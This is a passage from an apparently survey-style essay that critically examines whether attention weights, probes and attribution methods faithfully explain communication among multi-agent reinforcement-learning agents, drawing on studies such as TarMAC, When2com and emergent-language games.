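For the traffic task, Das and colleagues looked at how braking and attention varied by location. The hard version has four connected junctions on an 18-by-18 grid. Each car sees only the 3-by-3 area around it, and a collision carries a 10-point penalty. The trained cars tended to brake just before entering a junction. They attended most to cars that had passed a first junction but not yet reached a second. Das and colleagues call this intuitive because those cars have the observations most relevant to avoiding collisions.

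Together, the two findings do not show that a car about to enter a junction listens to the cars already inside and brakes if necessary. The attention map sorts weights by the location of the car that receives attention and leaves out the location of the car that gives it, so the cars listening to the middle of the grid could be anywhere. The cars may also brake where they do regardless of the messages they receive.

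Das and colleagues then compared the number of cars on the road with the number that received an attention weight above 0.1. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.49. It rose to 0.53 when they shifted one series by three steps to allow time for information about new cars to spread. They describe the relationship as loose, but conclude that TarMAC adapts to changes in team size.

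Some of this correlation would appear even if attention were unselective. If a car divides its attention evenly among all the cars present, each one gets more than 0.1 as long as there are no more than nine, so the number of attended cars equals the number of cars. If the count instead includes every car that anyone attends to, it also rises with the number of cars because there are more listeners. A fairer test would compare 0.49 with the correlation that even or random weights produce in the same traffic.

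### Why better performance does not validate the map

Das and colleagues also compared TarMAC with teams whose agents receive a plain average of all messages (CommNet, in the traffic task). The table gives success rates in percent. The traffic results are for one round of communication.

| Task | No communication | Plain average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find red, 30 × 30 image | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
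| All find red, 50 × 50 image | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Find different colors, 50 × 50 image | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Traffic, easy | 84.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Traffic, hard | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| All find the fireplace in a 3D house | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

In the larger image, attention made no difference when all agents had red as their target and gained 3.4 percentage points when the targets differed. This fits the idea that attention helps by giving each receiver a different mixture of messages, but the gain is about as large as its standard error (3.3 points, if the five training runs for each design are independent), so it could easily be noise. The 5.7-point gain on hard traffic has a standard error of 4.7 points. The fireplace task doesn't fit the idea very well either, since all four agents have the same target and attention still came out 4.6 points ahead.

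The clearest gain is on the hard traffic task, where TarMAC scored 97.1% with two rounds of communication, 18.2 points above CommNet, but 12.5 of those points came from the second round. On the largest predator-prey task, with ten predators, adding TarMAC's attention to IC3Net cut the average episode from 52.4 steps to 41.7, and a second round of communication cut it to 35.6.

Even a large and reliable gain would not show that people are reading the map correctly, because attention can help a team without picking out the right teammate. For example, TarMAC agents can also attend to their own messages, so a team might do better mainly because agents that have reached their targets ignore everyone else's messages.

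Another reason is that a success rate describes whole episodes, while a map describes one receiver at one moment. Attention could be essential at three steps of an episode and irrelevant at the other fifty, and all fifty-three maps would look equally meaningful. The comparison is also between separately trained teams, and agents trained with a plain average can learn to compensate, for example by sending values close to zero when they have nothing useful to report. A small gap between the two designs therefore doesn't mean a trained TarMAC agent could do without its weights.

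### Maps from other teams

Iqbal and Sha (2018) published an early attention map in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their Rover-Tower task, four rovers cannot see their surroundings, but four towers can. Each episode randomly pairs every rover with a tower, which can send it one of five signals to guide it to its destination. Iqbal and Sha plotted one rover's weights over the towers and found that it had learned to attend strongly to its own tower without explicit supervision to do so.

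This map is easier to check than most because the correct tower is known. But the attention is in the critic, which is used only during training, so the weights show whose observations and actions helped predict the rover's reward. They cannot show which tower the rover chose to listen to, because the rover receives signals only from its own tower.

Iqbal and Sha also trained a version with equal attention weights. It did poorly on Rover-Tower, but about as well as learned attention on their other two tasks (an average reward of −1.76 against −1.74 on one of them). They suggest this is because agents in those tasks share rewards, so the critic doesn't need to focus on particular agents. An attention map from either task might still look selective, even though selective weights brought almost no benefit.

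Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed G2ANet in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*. G2ANet first makes a yes-or-no decision about each pair of agents, then distributes weights among the agents that remain. The first step can exclude irrelevant agents completely, which softmax cannot do. In the one traffic moment the paper shows, the cars fall into four main groups, mostly near junctions. Within its group, car a gives more weight to cars c and d than to car e.

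Liu and colleagues conclude that each car has learned which others it can ignore. But cars at the same junction are close together, so a simple rule that links nearby cars could produce similar groups. The researchers argue that hand-written distance rules are too crude for large teams, but they do not compare their learned groups with those a distance rule would produce.

Performance is also hard to compare across papers. CommNet succeeded only 6.5% of the time on Liu and colleagues' hard traffic task, against 78.9% in Das and colleagues' experiments. Both tasks have 20 cars, but Liu and colleagues' cars see only their own position. How much attention appears to help can therefore depend heavily on details of the task.

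Researchers still publish readings of single episodes. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) follows three units through a StarCraft battle. The units attend to allies, enemies and their own history instead of messages, but the paper interprets the weights in the same way. According to the paper, two units attend to a third at step 8 "to protect the weakened ally", and at step 9 the weakened unit attends to its history to decide whether to retreat or counterattack. The weights alone don't reveal these purposes. The two units might attend to the third because its health has just changed, whether or not they go on to protect it. The explanation is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because the weights match the visible tactics, but whether it is faithful remains unknown.

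*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) plots the attention weights on two agents, one that sees and one that hears, over "a typical successful episode". Attention favors the seeing agent for about 200 steps, then moves to the hearing agent as the team approaches its goal. The paper says this confirms a learned routing policy. Plots of failed episodes would also help. If attention shifts the same way when the team fails, the shift can't explain the success. The shift might even depend on time and not on the goal, because the team gets closer to the goal as time passes in a successful episode.

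Some researchers interpret attention more cautiously. *Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) reports clear attention patterns in a simple game where one agent describes an object and another picks it out, but leaves open whether attention is as easy to interpret in more complex settings. *HyLaT* (2026) calls the attention between its language-model agents suggestive but says that attention patterns alone are not causal explanations.

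### Attention to agents that are out of range

A particularly puzzling map appears in Dolan, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*. They trained simulated satellites that act at different times and can exchange messages only when they are close together and active at the same moment. They plotted the weights of one satellite, agent 0, at three points in an episode:

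- At the start, agent 0 has no links, and its weights on all the others are exactly equal.
- At its time 6, it is close enough to communicate with agent 3, which gets a higher weight than the rest.
- At its time 18, it has links to agents 1 and 4, which get higher weights. Agent 2 also gets a fairly large weight, although agent 0 has no link to it.

Dolan and colleagues looked into the last result and found that agent 0 had communicated more often with agent 2 than with agents 3 and 4 during the episode. They conclude that the network has learned to balance how near a teammate is against how often it communicates.

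This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on one agent in one episode, and they formed it after seeing the weights. They could test it by measuring, across many episodes, whether more frequent contact predicts a higher weight among satellites at the same distance.

A more basic problem is that the plotted weights are hard to reconcile with the formula that Dolan and colleagues give for their network, in which an agent adds up information only from the nodes it has links to. Under that formula, a weight on agent 2 should have no effect at time 18, however large it is. The plotted weights may not be the ones that enter the sum, or the network may use links that the plot leaves out. The same uncertainty applies to the equal weights at the start. A reader who saw only the attention map would think that agent 0 was receiving information equally from all its teammates, when it could not receive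 any from them.

### Weights as a network of influence

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) use attention weights more carefully in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*. They simulated up to 1,000 agents that repeatedly guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each agent sees its neighbors' previous guesses, and some also get a noisy private clue. Agents earn reward both for being right and for agreeing with their neighbors. Seier and colleagues averaged the attention weights over 200 episodes and treated the result as a network of influence.

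They then compared this network with real behavior. Their agents had the same links as 1,000 users in the machine-learning community on Bluesky, a social network, and the real measure of attention was how often users liked each other's posts. Raw weights are hard to compare between users, because a weight of 0.5 is unremarkable from someone with two neighbors and extraordinary from someone with a hundred. To correct for this, Seier and colleagues multiplied each weight by the number of agents that the listener divides its attention among, counting the listener itself. They then averaged these products over everyone who attends to a given agent:

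$$C(i) = \frac{1}{|N^{\text{in}}(i)|}\sum_{j \in N^{\text{in}}(i)} |N^{\text{out}}(j)|\, w_{ji}.$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight that agent $j$ puts on agent $i$, $N^{\text{in}}(i)$ is the set of agents that attend to $i$, and $N^{\text{out}}(j)$ is the set that $j$ attends to. If all agents spread their attention evenly, each scores 1. A score of 2 means that the agents attending to $i$ give it about twice its even share. The simulated scores came closest to the real ones when agreement made up 80% of the reward.

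Seier and colleagues avoid several weaknesses of the single-episode maps by averaging over many episodes, comparing the weights with outside data and including simple alternatives. They also report results that count against their model. The learned weights were competitive with the best simple formulas, one of which measures how many neighbors two users have in common and involves no learning agents. The learned weights were a poor fit for a network of 475 members of the US Congress. Seier and colleagues think this is because politicians also care about influence and reputation, which their model leaves out.

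They also acknowledge that the network's weights "cannot, in general, be uniquely inferred", because an agent's attention changes with the guesses it receives. But when they extracted the weights another way, by making all the neighbors' guesses identical, the typical agent's weights changed by only about 1%.

The match with Bluesky is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Seier and colleagues compared the spread of scores among users who receive attention from the same number of people. Two such users could swap scores without affecting the fit, so the model could match the overall pattern while being wrong about who is influential. The resemblance to human likes also doesn't show whether the simulated agents' guesses depend on the neighbors they attend to.

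### Explanations "at zero cost"

Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about attention, in *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*. Their agents divide power, bandwidth and computing capacity among three virtual networks, or slices, of a mobile network: one for urgent traffic, one for broadband and one for large numbers of small devices. Six attention modules influence the agents' decisions, and the attention weights serve as explanations for operators.

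In the main example, delay on the urgent slice suddenly rises. One module puts a weight of 0.89 on an overflowing buffer, and another puts 0.76 on interference from the broadband slice. The agents raise the urgent slice's share of power from 25% to 42% and cut broadband's from 45% to 30%. The delay falls from 1.15 to 0.98 milliseconds, just below the 1-millisecond limit.

A weight can explain an agent's decision only if the agent uses it to choose an action, but that use alone doesn't make the explanation faithful, contrary to what Fatehi and colleagues argue. TarMAC agents also use their weights to choose actions, and a large weight can still have no effect.

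They do include a measure of faithfulness in training. Agents earn part of their reward for a high value of

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{faith}} = \operatorname{Corr}\!\left(\mathcal{A}(s),\; \left|\frac{\partial U}{\partial s}\right|\right),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of attention weights on the features of the network's state $s$, and $U$ is the overall quality of service. The measure is high when the agents attend to the features that affect service quality the most. But a faithful explanation has to identify the features that affected the *decision*. Suppose service quality depends heavily on the buffer, while the agents' allocation would be the same whether the buffer was full or empty. Attention to the buffer would then score well on this measure and still give the wrong explanation of what the agents did.

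Two other parts of the reward favor weights concentrated on few features and weights that stay similar in similar situations. Both make the explanations easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, and they may even make a misleading map harder to spot.

Fatehi and colleagues give their system an explainability score of 89%, against 15% for a similar system without these modules, but they do not explain how they measured it or report the faithfulness correlation after training. They never change a weight to see whether the allocation changes. One of the six modules is called "counterfactual attention", but it compares possible actions when making a decision and doesn't check whether the explanation of that decision is right. A simple test would be to set the weight on broadband interference to zero during the spike and see whether the agents still take power from broadband.

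"Zero cost" refers only to computation, since the agents calculate the weights anyway. Fatehi and colleagues report a 5.8% performance loss relative to a system without explanations, and attribute it to cases where the attention modules rule out good but unintuitive allocations.

### Turning a map into a hypothesis

Studies of single agents have the same problems. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used heat maps to explain the behavior of single agents, mostly in video games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the 46 relied on attention maps, and none of those had further evidence.

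Atrey and colleagues then ran tests of their own on some explanations. In the game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through it. One type of heat map is bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right, the bright area did not follow. They recommend using such maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

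Attention maps can expose mistakes in the design or the code, such as weight on teammates that have already left the task. The satellites' equal weights are odd enough that a researcher should check the code. Patterns that hold across many episodes can also suggest what the agents have learned. In one of Seier and colleagues' simulations, for example, agents rewarded only for accuracy gave extra weight to neighbors who connected separate clusters, which would be a sensible way to get new information.

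If TarMAC's signatures encode color, whenever a teammate passes over blue, agents looking for blue should attend more to that teammate and agents looking for red should not. Researchers could test this prediction with recordings of a few hundred episodes. Recordings cannot show whether agent 4 found blue because of agent 2's message, since agent 4 might have gone the same way without it. To find out, they would have to change the message and rerun the episode.

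## Tests where the sender, the recipient or the meaning is known

In the color search, several teammates might have had something useful to tell agent 4, so nobody can be sure which one it should have attended to. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a task in which only one teammate has the missing information, or in which they know what each message has to describe. They can then mark an attention map right or wrong instead of judging whether it looks sensible.

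### Drones that need another drone's view

In *Who2com*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2020) built such a task with five simulated drones. One drone has to label every pixel of its camera image as road, grass, building and so on. The researchers blurred that image, added noise, and gave a clean copy to one of the other four drones. If the first drone gets its information from that partner, it can label the image nearly as well as if its own copy were clean.

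The drone first compresses its blurred image into a short query $q_j$ and broadcasts it. Each of the other drones compares the query with a signature $k_i$ computed from its own image, and returns the score

$$s_{ji} = q_j^{\top} W k_i.$$

The first drone then connects to the partner with the highest score and receives detailed image features from it. The learned matrix $W$ allows the query and the signature to differ in length, so the drone broadcasts a query of only 8 numbers, while its partners store signatures of 1,024 numbers without sending them. (In TarMAC, agents send the signature and keep the query.) During training, the drone takes a softmax-weighted sum of all four partners' features, because a hard choice would block the gradient. The training signal comes only from the pixel labels, which don't identify the right partner.

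To check the choices, Liu and colleagues labeled the right partner by hand in the test images. A version that always sends the same constant query found that partner 25.52% of the time, about as often as guessing among four would. In the main comparison, this version labeled 65.31% of pixels correctly, fewer than the 68.79% for a drone working from its blurred image alone. With a real query, pixel accuracy rose to 84.57%, close to the 88.14% for a clean image. A system that received the features of all four partners reached only 72.58%, so the gain came from picking the right drone, not from having more data.

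The query mattered much less in three other versions of the task, where no drone has a clean copy and the partners' views only partly overlap with the blurred one. In one version, accuracy was 80.42% with a real query and 78.10% without one, and the gap was under 0.3 points in the other two. In all three, each partner first uses the drones' positions to warp its image to the blurred drone's viewpoint. The warped image shows how much the views overlap, so the partner's signature can indicate its usefulness whatever the query contains. An attention map from these versions could correctly identify the best partner, but it would be a mistake to read it as the partner's answer to a specific request.

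### Drones that may not need help

In *Who2com*, the drone with the bad camera is known in advance and always asks for help. *When2com* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) drops both assumptions. Each drone compares its query with every drone's signature, including its own. A softmax turns each drone's scores into attention weights, and the system deletes every weight below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of drones. If a drone's only remaining weight is on itself, it requests nothing.

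Suppose one of six drones has a weight of 0.05 on itself and weights of 0.62, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03 on the others. The cut-off is about 0.17, so the drone receives features only from the two partners with weights of 0.62 and 0.20. These weights add up to 0.82, and the system does not rescale them. Oddly, a drone that spreads its attention perfectly evenly keeps all its links, although it prefers none of them.

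Liu and colleagues tested several variants:

- **One possible request.** One of five drones has a degraded image in half of its frames, and another drone has the clean copy.
- **Several requests.** Several drones have degraded images, and each has a clean copy somewhere in the team.
- **Several requests, partial help.** There are no clean copies, only drones whose views sometimes overlap.
- **Shape recognition.** Nine agents see three objects from three angles each, with one degraded image per object, and have to name the type of object.

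The table gives results for drones with degraded images in the second and third variants. The score, out of 100, measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

| Communication | Links per drone (clean copy / partial) | Score, clean copy | Score, partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 30.1 | 25.2 |
| Random partner | 1 / 1 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| CommNet | 5 / 4 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
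| Who2com | 1 / 1 | 32.0 | 27.0 |
| TarMAC | 5 / 4 | 51.1 | 29.8 |
| When2com | 0.77 / 1.08 | 56.5 | 30.4 |
| None needed (clean images) | 0 / 0 | 57.9 | 47.9 |

When2com recovers about 95% of what the degraded drones had lost when a clean copy exists, and about 23% when none does. In the clean-copy variant, CommNet does worse than no communication because its plain average includes every irrelevant and noisy view.

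Who2com's low score probably comes from choosing partners badly, perhaps because several of the candidates now had noisy images too. Liu and colleagues attribute the score to Who2com having to request information even when a drone doesn't need any. That could explain a loss for drones with good images, but the drones in this table do need a partner, and Who2com gives them one.

For the variant with one possible request, they also measured directly how often the drone communicates when it needs to, and how often it then picks the right group. They plotted both measures without giving figures, and report that When2com did significantly better than random choice and than a version in which each drone decides from its own image alone. The shape task allows a rough estimate of how often agents chose the right partner. Agents with degraded images named 55.02% of objects correctly on their own,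 80.72% with When2com and 83.66% with clean images. If the right partner restored full accuracy and a wrong one changed nothing, agents would have chosen the right one about 90% of the time.

This is much better evidence than a heat map that looks sensible. The right partner is known, the drones were never told which one it is, and deleted links carry no image features, so the gain has to come through the remaining links. Those links therefore show which partner a drone relies on, but not that the partner addressed it, because a partner answers any query that matches its signature.

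Even in these tests, the right answer is sometimes unclear. In one of the shape examples, an agent with a good image still links to an agent with a more informative view of the same object. Strict scoring would count that link as unnecessary, although it might well help.

Later work rarely scores the choice of partner. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) uses attention to select partners among language-model agents, but it evaluates the selection by gains in accuracy. Like TarMAC's success rates, these gains don't measure how often attention selected the right partner.

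### Two symbols for two pieces of clothing

The drone tests did not examine the content of messages, but Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky tried to read it from attention in *Emergent Communication with Attention*, using a game with two agents. The speaker sees an image of two items of clothing, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker, and sends two symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The listener has to find the image with the same two types of clothing in a set. The ten types of clothing make 45 possible pairs. The researchers trained the agents on 30 of them and kept the other 15 for testing.

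The attention here is over regions of an image, not over teammates. The speaker sets new weights on a 7-by-7 grid of regions for each symbol it produces, and the listener does the same for each symbol it reads. To connect a symbol with an item, Ri and colleagues calculated the center of the attention,

$$\bar{x} = \sum_p a_p x_p,$$

where $a_p$ is the weight on region $p$ and $x_p$ is its position. If the center fell inside the box around an item, they counted the symbol as referring to that item. They then tallied the results over many images and found that the symbols fell into three groups:

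- Some symbols always referred to one type of clothing. An ideal code would consist of ten of these.
- Some covered several types that look alike. One stood for pullovers, coats and shirts, and another for sandals, sneakers and boots.
- For a few, the attention did not settle on anything in particular. Ri and colleagues call these gibberish.

The speaker's and the listener's tallies agreed in almost all cases. This is a good sign because the two agents see different examples of the same types, in different places, during the game. The symbols therefore can't simply refer to positions or to individual pictures.

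The center of attention is a crude measure, though. If attention is split evenly between two items, its center lies in the empty space between them and the rule yields no reference. If attention is spread evenly over the whole image, its center is the middle of the image, where an item will sometimes be by chance. With items 48 pixels wide placed at random on a 224-pixel canvas, this would happen in roughly one image in seven.

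### Were the gibberish symbols meaningless?

To find out whether the unfocused symbols conveyed anything, Ri and colleagues had one pair of agents play with all 45 pairs of types as candidates. The listener succeeded 45.3% of the time overall, but only 27.7% when the message contained a gibberish symbol. They conclude that these symbols result from failed training and are not a code that people can't read.

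The drop supports them up to a point, but 27.7% is surprisingly high. Guessing among 45 candidates would succeed 2.2% of the time. If the gibberish symbol carried no information and the other symbol identified one item perfectly, the listener would be right only about 11% of the time, because nine pairs contain that item. The gibberish symbol must therefore have narrowed the choice further. Perhaps the speaker used it mainly for certain types of clothing without consistently attending to them. A symbol can have meaning even when the attention map doesn't show what that meaning is.

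Ri and colleagues also compared the speaker's weights $a^S$ with the listener's weights $a^L$ on the same image, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(a^S \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(a^L \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a^S + a^L).$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. $D$ is zero if both agents attend to exactly the same regions and reaches its maximum if their attention doesn't overlap. It tended to be lower in successful rounds than in failed ones, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). So agreement on where to look predicts success to some degree, but it may not cause it. For example, a coat that looks like a shirt could scatter both agents' attention and also lead the listener to pick the wrong image.

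The results also come from favorable conditions. Ri and colleagues report results for the ten agents that did best on the unfamiliar pairs in each setting, and the items sit apart on a black background. Weaker agents could well have more gibberish. The link between symbol and item is also a correlation. A direct test would replace the speaker's symbol for sneakers with its symbol for bags and check whether the listener then picks an image with a bag.

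In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), each agent sees its partner's previous attention map, and training penalizes the two agents for focusing on different objects. This may help them coordinate, but because training directly produces the agreement between their maps, that agreement is not independent evidence that they understand each other.

### Reading messages with a probe

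Researchers can also interpret messages without using attention. They record many messages together with a fact about each situation, then train a probe to predict the fact from the message. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to four predators that broadcast strings of bits or other messages and combine them using attention. The predators can't see each other, and at least two must be next to a prey to catch it.

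One probe predicted an agent's action from the message that agent sent. Li and colleagues treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of positive signaling. Accuracy was generally higher with longer messages. At most lengths it was highest with continuous messages, but 32-bit strings gave higher accuracy than continuous messages did.

A second probe predicted an agent's action from the aggregated message it had received, after the researchers removed the agent's own contribution and rescaled the remaining weights. They treat this as positive listening, but Lowe and colleagues' definition involves changing the message the agent receives, which the probe doesn't do. Suppose two predators see a prey to the east. One sends a message that means "east", and the other goes east because it has seen the prey. The probe can predict the second predator's action perfectly from a message the predator ignores.

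Unusually, the policy in this system receives the attention weights as well as the aggregated message, so two sets of weights that produce the same aggregated message can lead to different actions. When Li and colleagues gave every message the same weight, performance fell much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for the missing weights, presumably through changes in magnitude.

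Their last experiment is closer to a practical test of meaning. They arranged recorded observations on a two-dimensional map so that similar ones were close together, and labeled each with which of 16 messages the agent had sent. Observations that clustered together mostly had the same message. A person then replaced one agent's messages by finding each new observation's place on the map and sending the most common message nearby. The team did slightly worse than with the agent's own messages but better than with random ones.

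The comparison with random messages shows that the choice of message matters to the team, and the person's results show that the map captures much of the code. But the person didn't need to know what any message meant, just as a tourist can match a situation to a phrasebook page and read out the sentence. The experiment was also small, with 20 episodes for the person and 200 for each alternative.

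### Why a decodable fact may go unused

A successful probe shows that the message contains a fact, or at least something correlated with it. As with any positive signaling, the receiver may still ignore that information.

Suppose a message consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the prey is to the north and −1 if it is to the south, and the second is the sender's speed. If the receiver's network multiplies the first number by zero, the prey's direction has no effect on what the receiver does, but a probe can still decode it from the message with 100% accuracy.

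Attention can lose information when it combines messages. Suppose two scouts each send 1 if they see the prey and 0 if they don't, and the receiver gives them equal weight. If only one scout sees the prey, a probe on the separate messages can identify which one. The receiver can't, because the aggregated message is 0.5 either way. A probe on the separate messages can therefore find facts that never reach the receiver's policy, so a probe on the aggregated message is more relevant to questions about listening.

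A probe can also miss information that the receiver could use. For example, a sender could set two bits equal when the prey is to the north and different when it is to the south. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, would do no better than chance, but a receiver with a more flexible network could easily decode the bits.

Experiments support these worries, though the best evidence comes from single models rather than teams. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a linear probe on questions that a language model had answered wrongly. The probe still recovered the right answer from the model's last layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of error in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network's state that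 represent the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though a probe could recover little about the count.

A probe may also learn something the model hasn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, and that even a simple one may detect a different feature that happens to accompany the fact. A common safeguard, which *Before the Choice* (2026) traces to Hewitt and Liang, is to check the probe's selectivity by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its score on the real fact means little. *Before the Choice* also cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found high probe accuracy for properties that a model did not need for its task.

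Selectivity doesn't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. To test that, researchers have to delete the information the probe relies on and measure how the model's behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a method for doing this, called amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues, who developed it, found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the task. The deletion has to be complete, or the model may use what is left. It also has to leave other information intact, or the model may fail for unrelated reasons.

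Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, apply the same distinction to language models that send each other internal vectors instead of text. One of their measures is whether a probe can predict from the message whether the sender's own answer was right. They count this only as signaling. They credit the receiver with using the content only if its behavior changes when they substitute a message about a different question.

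### Attributing an action to a message

Feature attribution starts from the receiver's action instead of the message, and estimates how much each input contributed to it. Meli, Morasso and colleagues, in *What are you saying?*, used a standard method called integrated gradients. It compares the actual input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, moves from one to the other in small steps, and adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each input along the way:

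$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,dt.$$

For example, suppose the receiver's output is $2m + 3p$, where $m$ is the message and $p$ is the position. If $m$ is 0.1, $p$ is 1 and the baseline is zero, the attributions are 0.2 for the message and 3 for the position. They add up to the change in output, so each one depends on what the receiver does with the input, unlike an attention weight.

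In the experiment, three agents had to reach three targets without colliding. The learned messages received no significant attribution, and the agent's actions depended mostly on its own velocity and the position of one target. Meli and colleagues then ran a causal-discovery algorithm, which looks for variables that remain statistically related after accounting for the others, on recordings of the trained team. It found links between the messages of different agents, and between the messages of agents 0 and 1 and each other's position and velocity. Meli and colleagues conclude that messages influence behavior in ways that attribution misses.

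The two results are hard to combine in this way, because messages that had no effect on any agent's actions could not affect positions either. Attribution might have missed a small effect, or an effect on agents other than the one whose results the paper shows. But the links between messages and positions could also have arisen without any influence. Each agent computes its messages from an observation that includes the other agents' coordinates, so the two will be related even if no agent responds to the messages. The agents may also have little need of the messages, since they can already see where the others are. Sending random messages to the trained team would show which explanation is right.

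### Showing the subject of a message

Designers can limit what goes into messages instead of decoding them afterwards. *Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication via Information Gating* (2025) describes agents that each learn to select which parts of their observations to communicate. A separate model links words to features of the observation, so that people can see the selection in familiar terms. The method is meant to show what a message is about while letting the agents encode its content in any form they find useful. For instance, an observer might see that a message is about the enemy's position without being able to read the position from it.

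*M2I2* (2025) similarly examines agents in a combat game, which learn to mask some features of their observations before sharing them. In the first 80% of each episode, when the agents are mostly exploring, they mask the enemy's location least. In the last 20%, when they fight, they share the enemy's health more often. This pattern fits what the agents need at each stage, but, as with many attention maps, the explanation came after the pattern was observed.

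Unlike an attention map, a gate can rule out a feature's direct influence on a message, provided the agent computes the message only from features that pass the gate. The indirect influence can still be large. An agent that shares an enemy's health also reveals that it can see an enemy, even if the gate blocks the visibility feature. The pattern of open and closed gates can also carry information, for example if the agent shares its own health only when an enemy is to the north. If the agent has a memory, a feature it saw earlier may affect a later message.

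An open gate proves less than a closed one, because the agent may let a feature through and then not encode it, or encode it for a receiver that ignores it. An open gate shows only what a message could be about. Researchers still need a probe to find out whether the message contains the feature, and an intervention to find out whether any receiver uses it.

### From simple tasks to harder ones

*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) points out that explanations of trained agents generally have no ground truth to compare them with. The tasks above provide only part of that ground truth. Their designers know which partner has the missing view or which clothes are in the picture, so they know what a successful agent needs, but not how a particular agent succeeded. This difference is small for When2com because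 its deleted links carry no image features. In a system like TarMAC, where every message gets through, attention to the right partner would be weaker evidence of how the agent succeeded.

These tasks also make communication unusually necessary. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) compared five language models on tasks where the receiver needs a fact that only the sender has, and on tasks where it doesn't. The right message content made almost as much difference as possible on the first kind of task, but its effect was small or undetectable on the second. Most teams in earlier sections are somewhere in between, since two cars at a junction may see the same third car, and a predator may find the prey by itself. An attention map that was accurate when one drone had the only clean image may be much less accurate for those teams.

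The drones also had an easier time learning. *Be My Eye* (2026) notes that When2com and similar systems mainly optimize communication for perception, not for the actions that follow. A drone gets a correction for every pixel in every image, while a TarMAC agent gets a reward that depends on the whole team's actions over many steps, so it has much less information about which message helped.

Readable codes can quickly become hard to read as tasks grow. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) trained a speaker and a listener on several small problems and compiled a dictionary of their messages. With four possible observations and two characters, every observation got its own message. With ten observations and three characters, all but one did. With a much larger set of observations, the agents developed consistent messages for only a small share.

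The clearest match between messages and meanings came from a task with six shapes in two colors. The agents used the characters b, d and e for red shapes and a, c and f for blue ones. A red vertical line was "b", a red diagonal cross "e" and a red upright cross "be". The blue versions were "c", "a" and "ca". But when the speaker had to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a 3-by-3 grid, it distinguished only two areas, although it had 27 possible messages for nine positions. Bhardwaj attributes this to the difficulty of finding a shared code by chance.

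Researchers could plant known answers in realistic tasks as well as in toy ones. In predator-prey, for example, they could start some test episodes with the prey in view of only one predator, and count how often the others attend to that predator and then head for the prey. Comparing these episodes with ordinary ones would also show whether attention differs when the answer is easy to check.

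## What tests on text classifiers found

Most experiments that change attention weights come from research on text. Text classifiers are convenient to test because they read a document and give one answer, with no teammates or later steps to account for. In 2019 researchers ran several such experiments and disagreed sharply about whether attention explains a model's answers. Their dispute produced most of the tests still in use.

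The classifiers worked much like a TarMAC receiver. An encoder turned each word into a vector, attention gave each vector a weight, and a final layer computed the answer from the weighted sum. The encoder was usually a recurrent network that read the text forwards and backwards, so each word's vector also reflected the words around it.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on movie reviews, tweets, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, questions about short texts, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other.

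They measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. *Leave-one-out* importance is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. They then ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average agreement between attention and gradients.

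| Task | Recurrent encoder | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive? | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Is a post about hockey or baseball? | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Is a patient's anemia acute or chronic? | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
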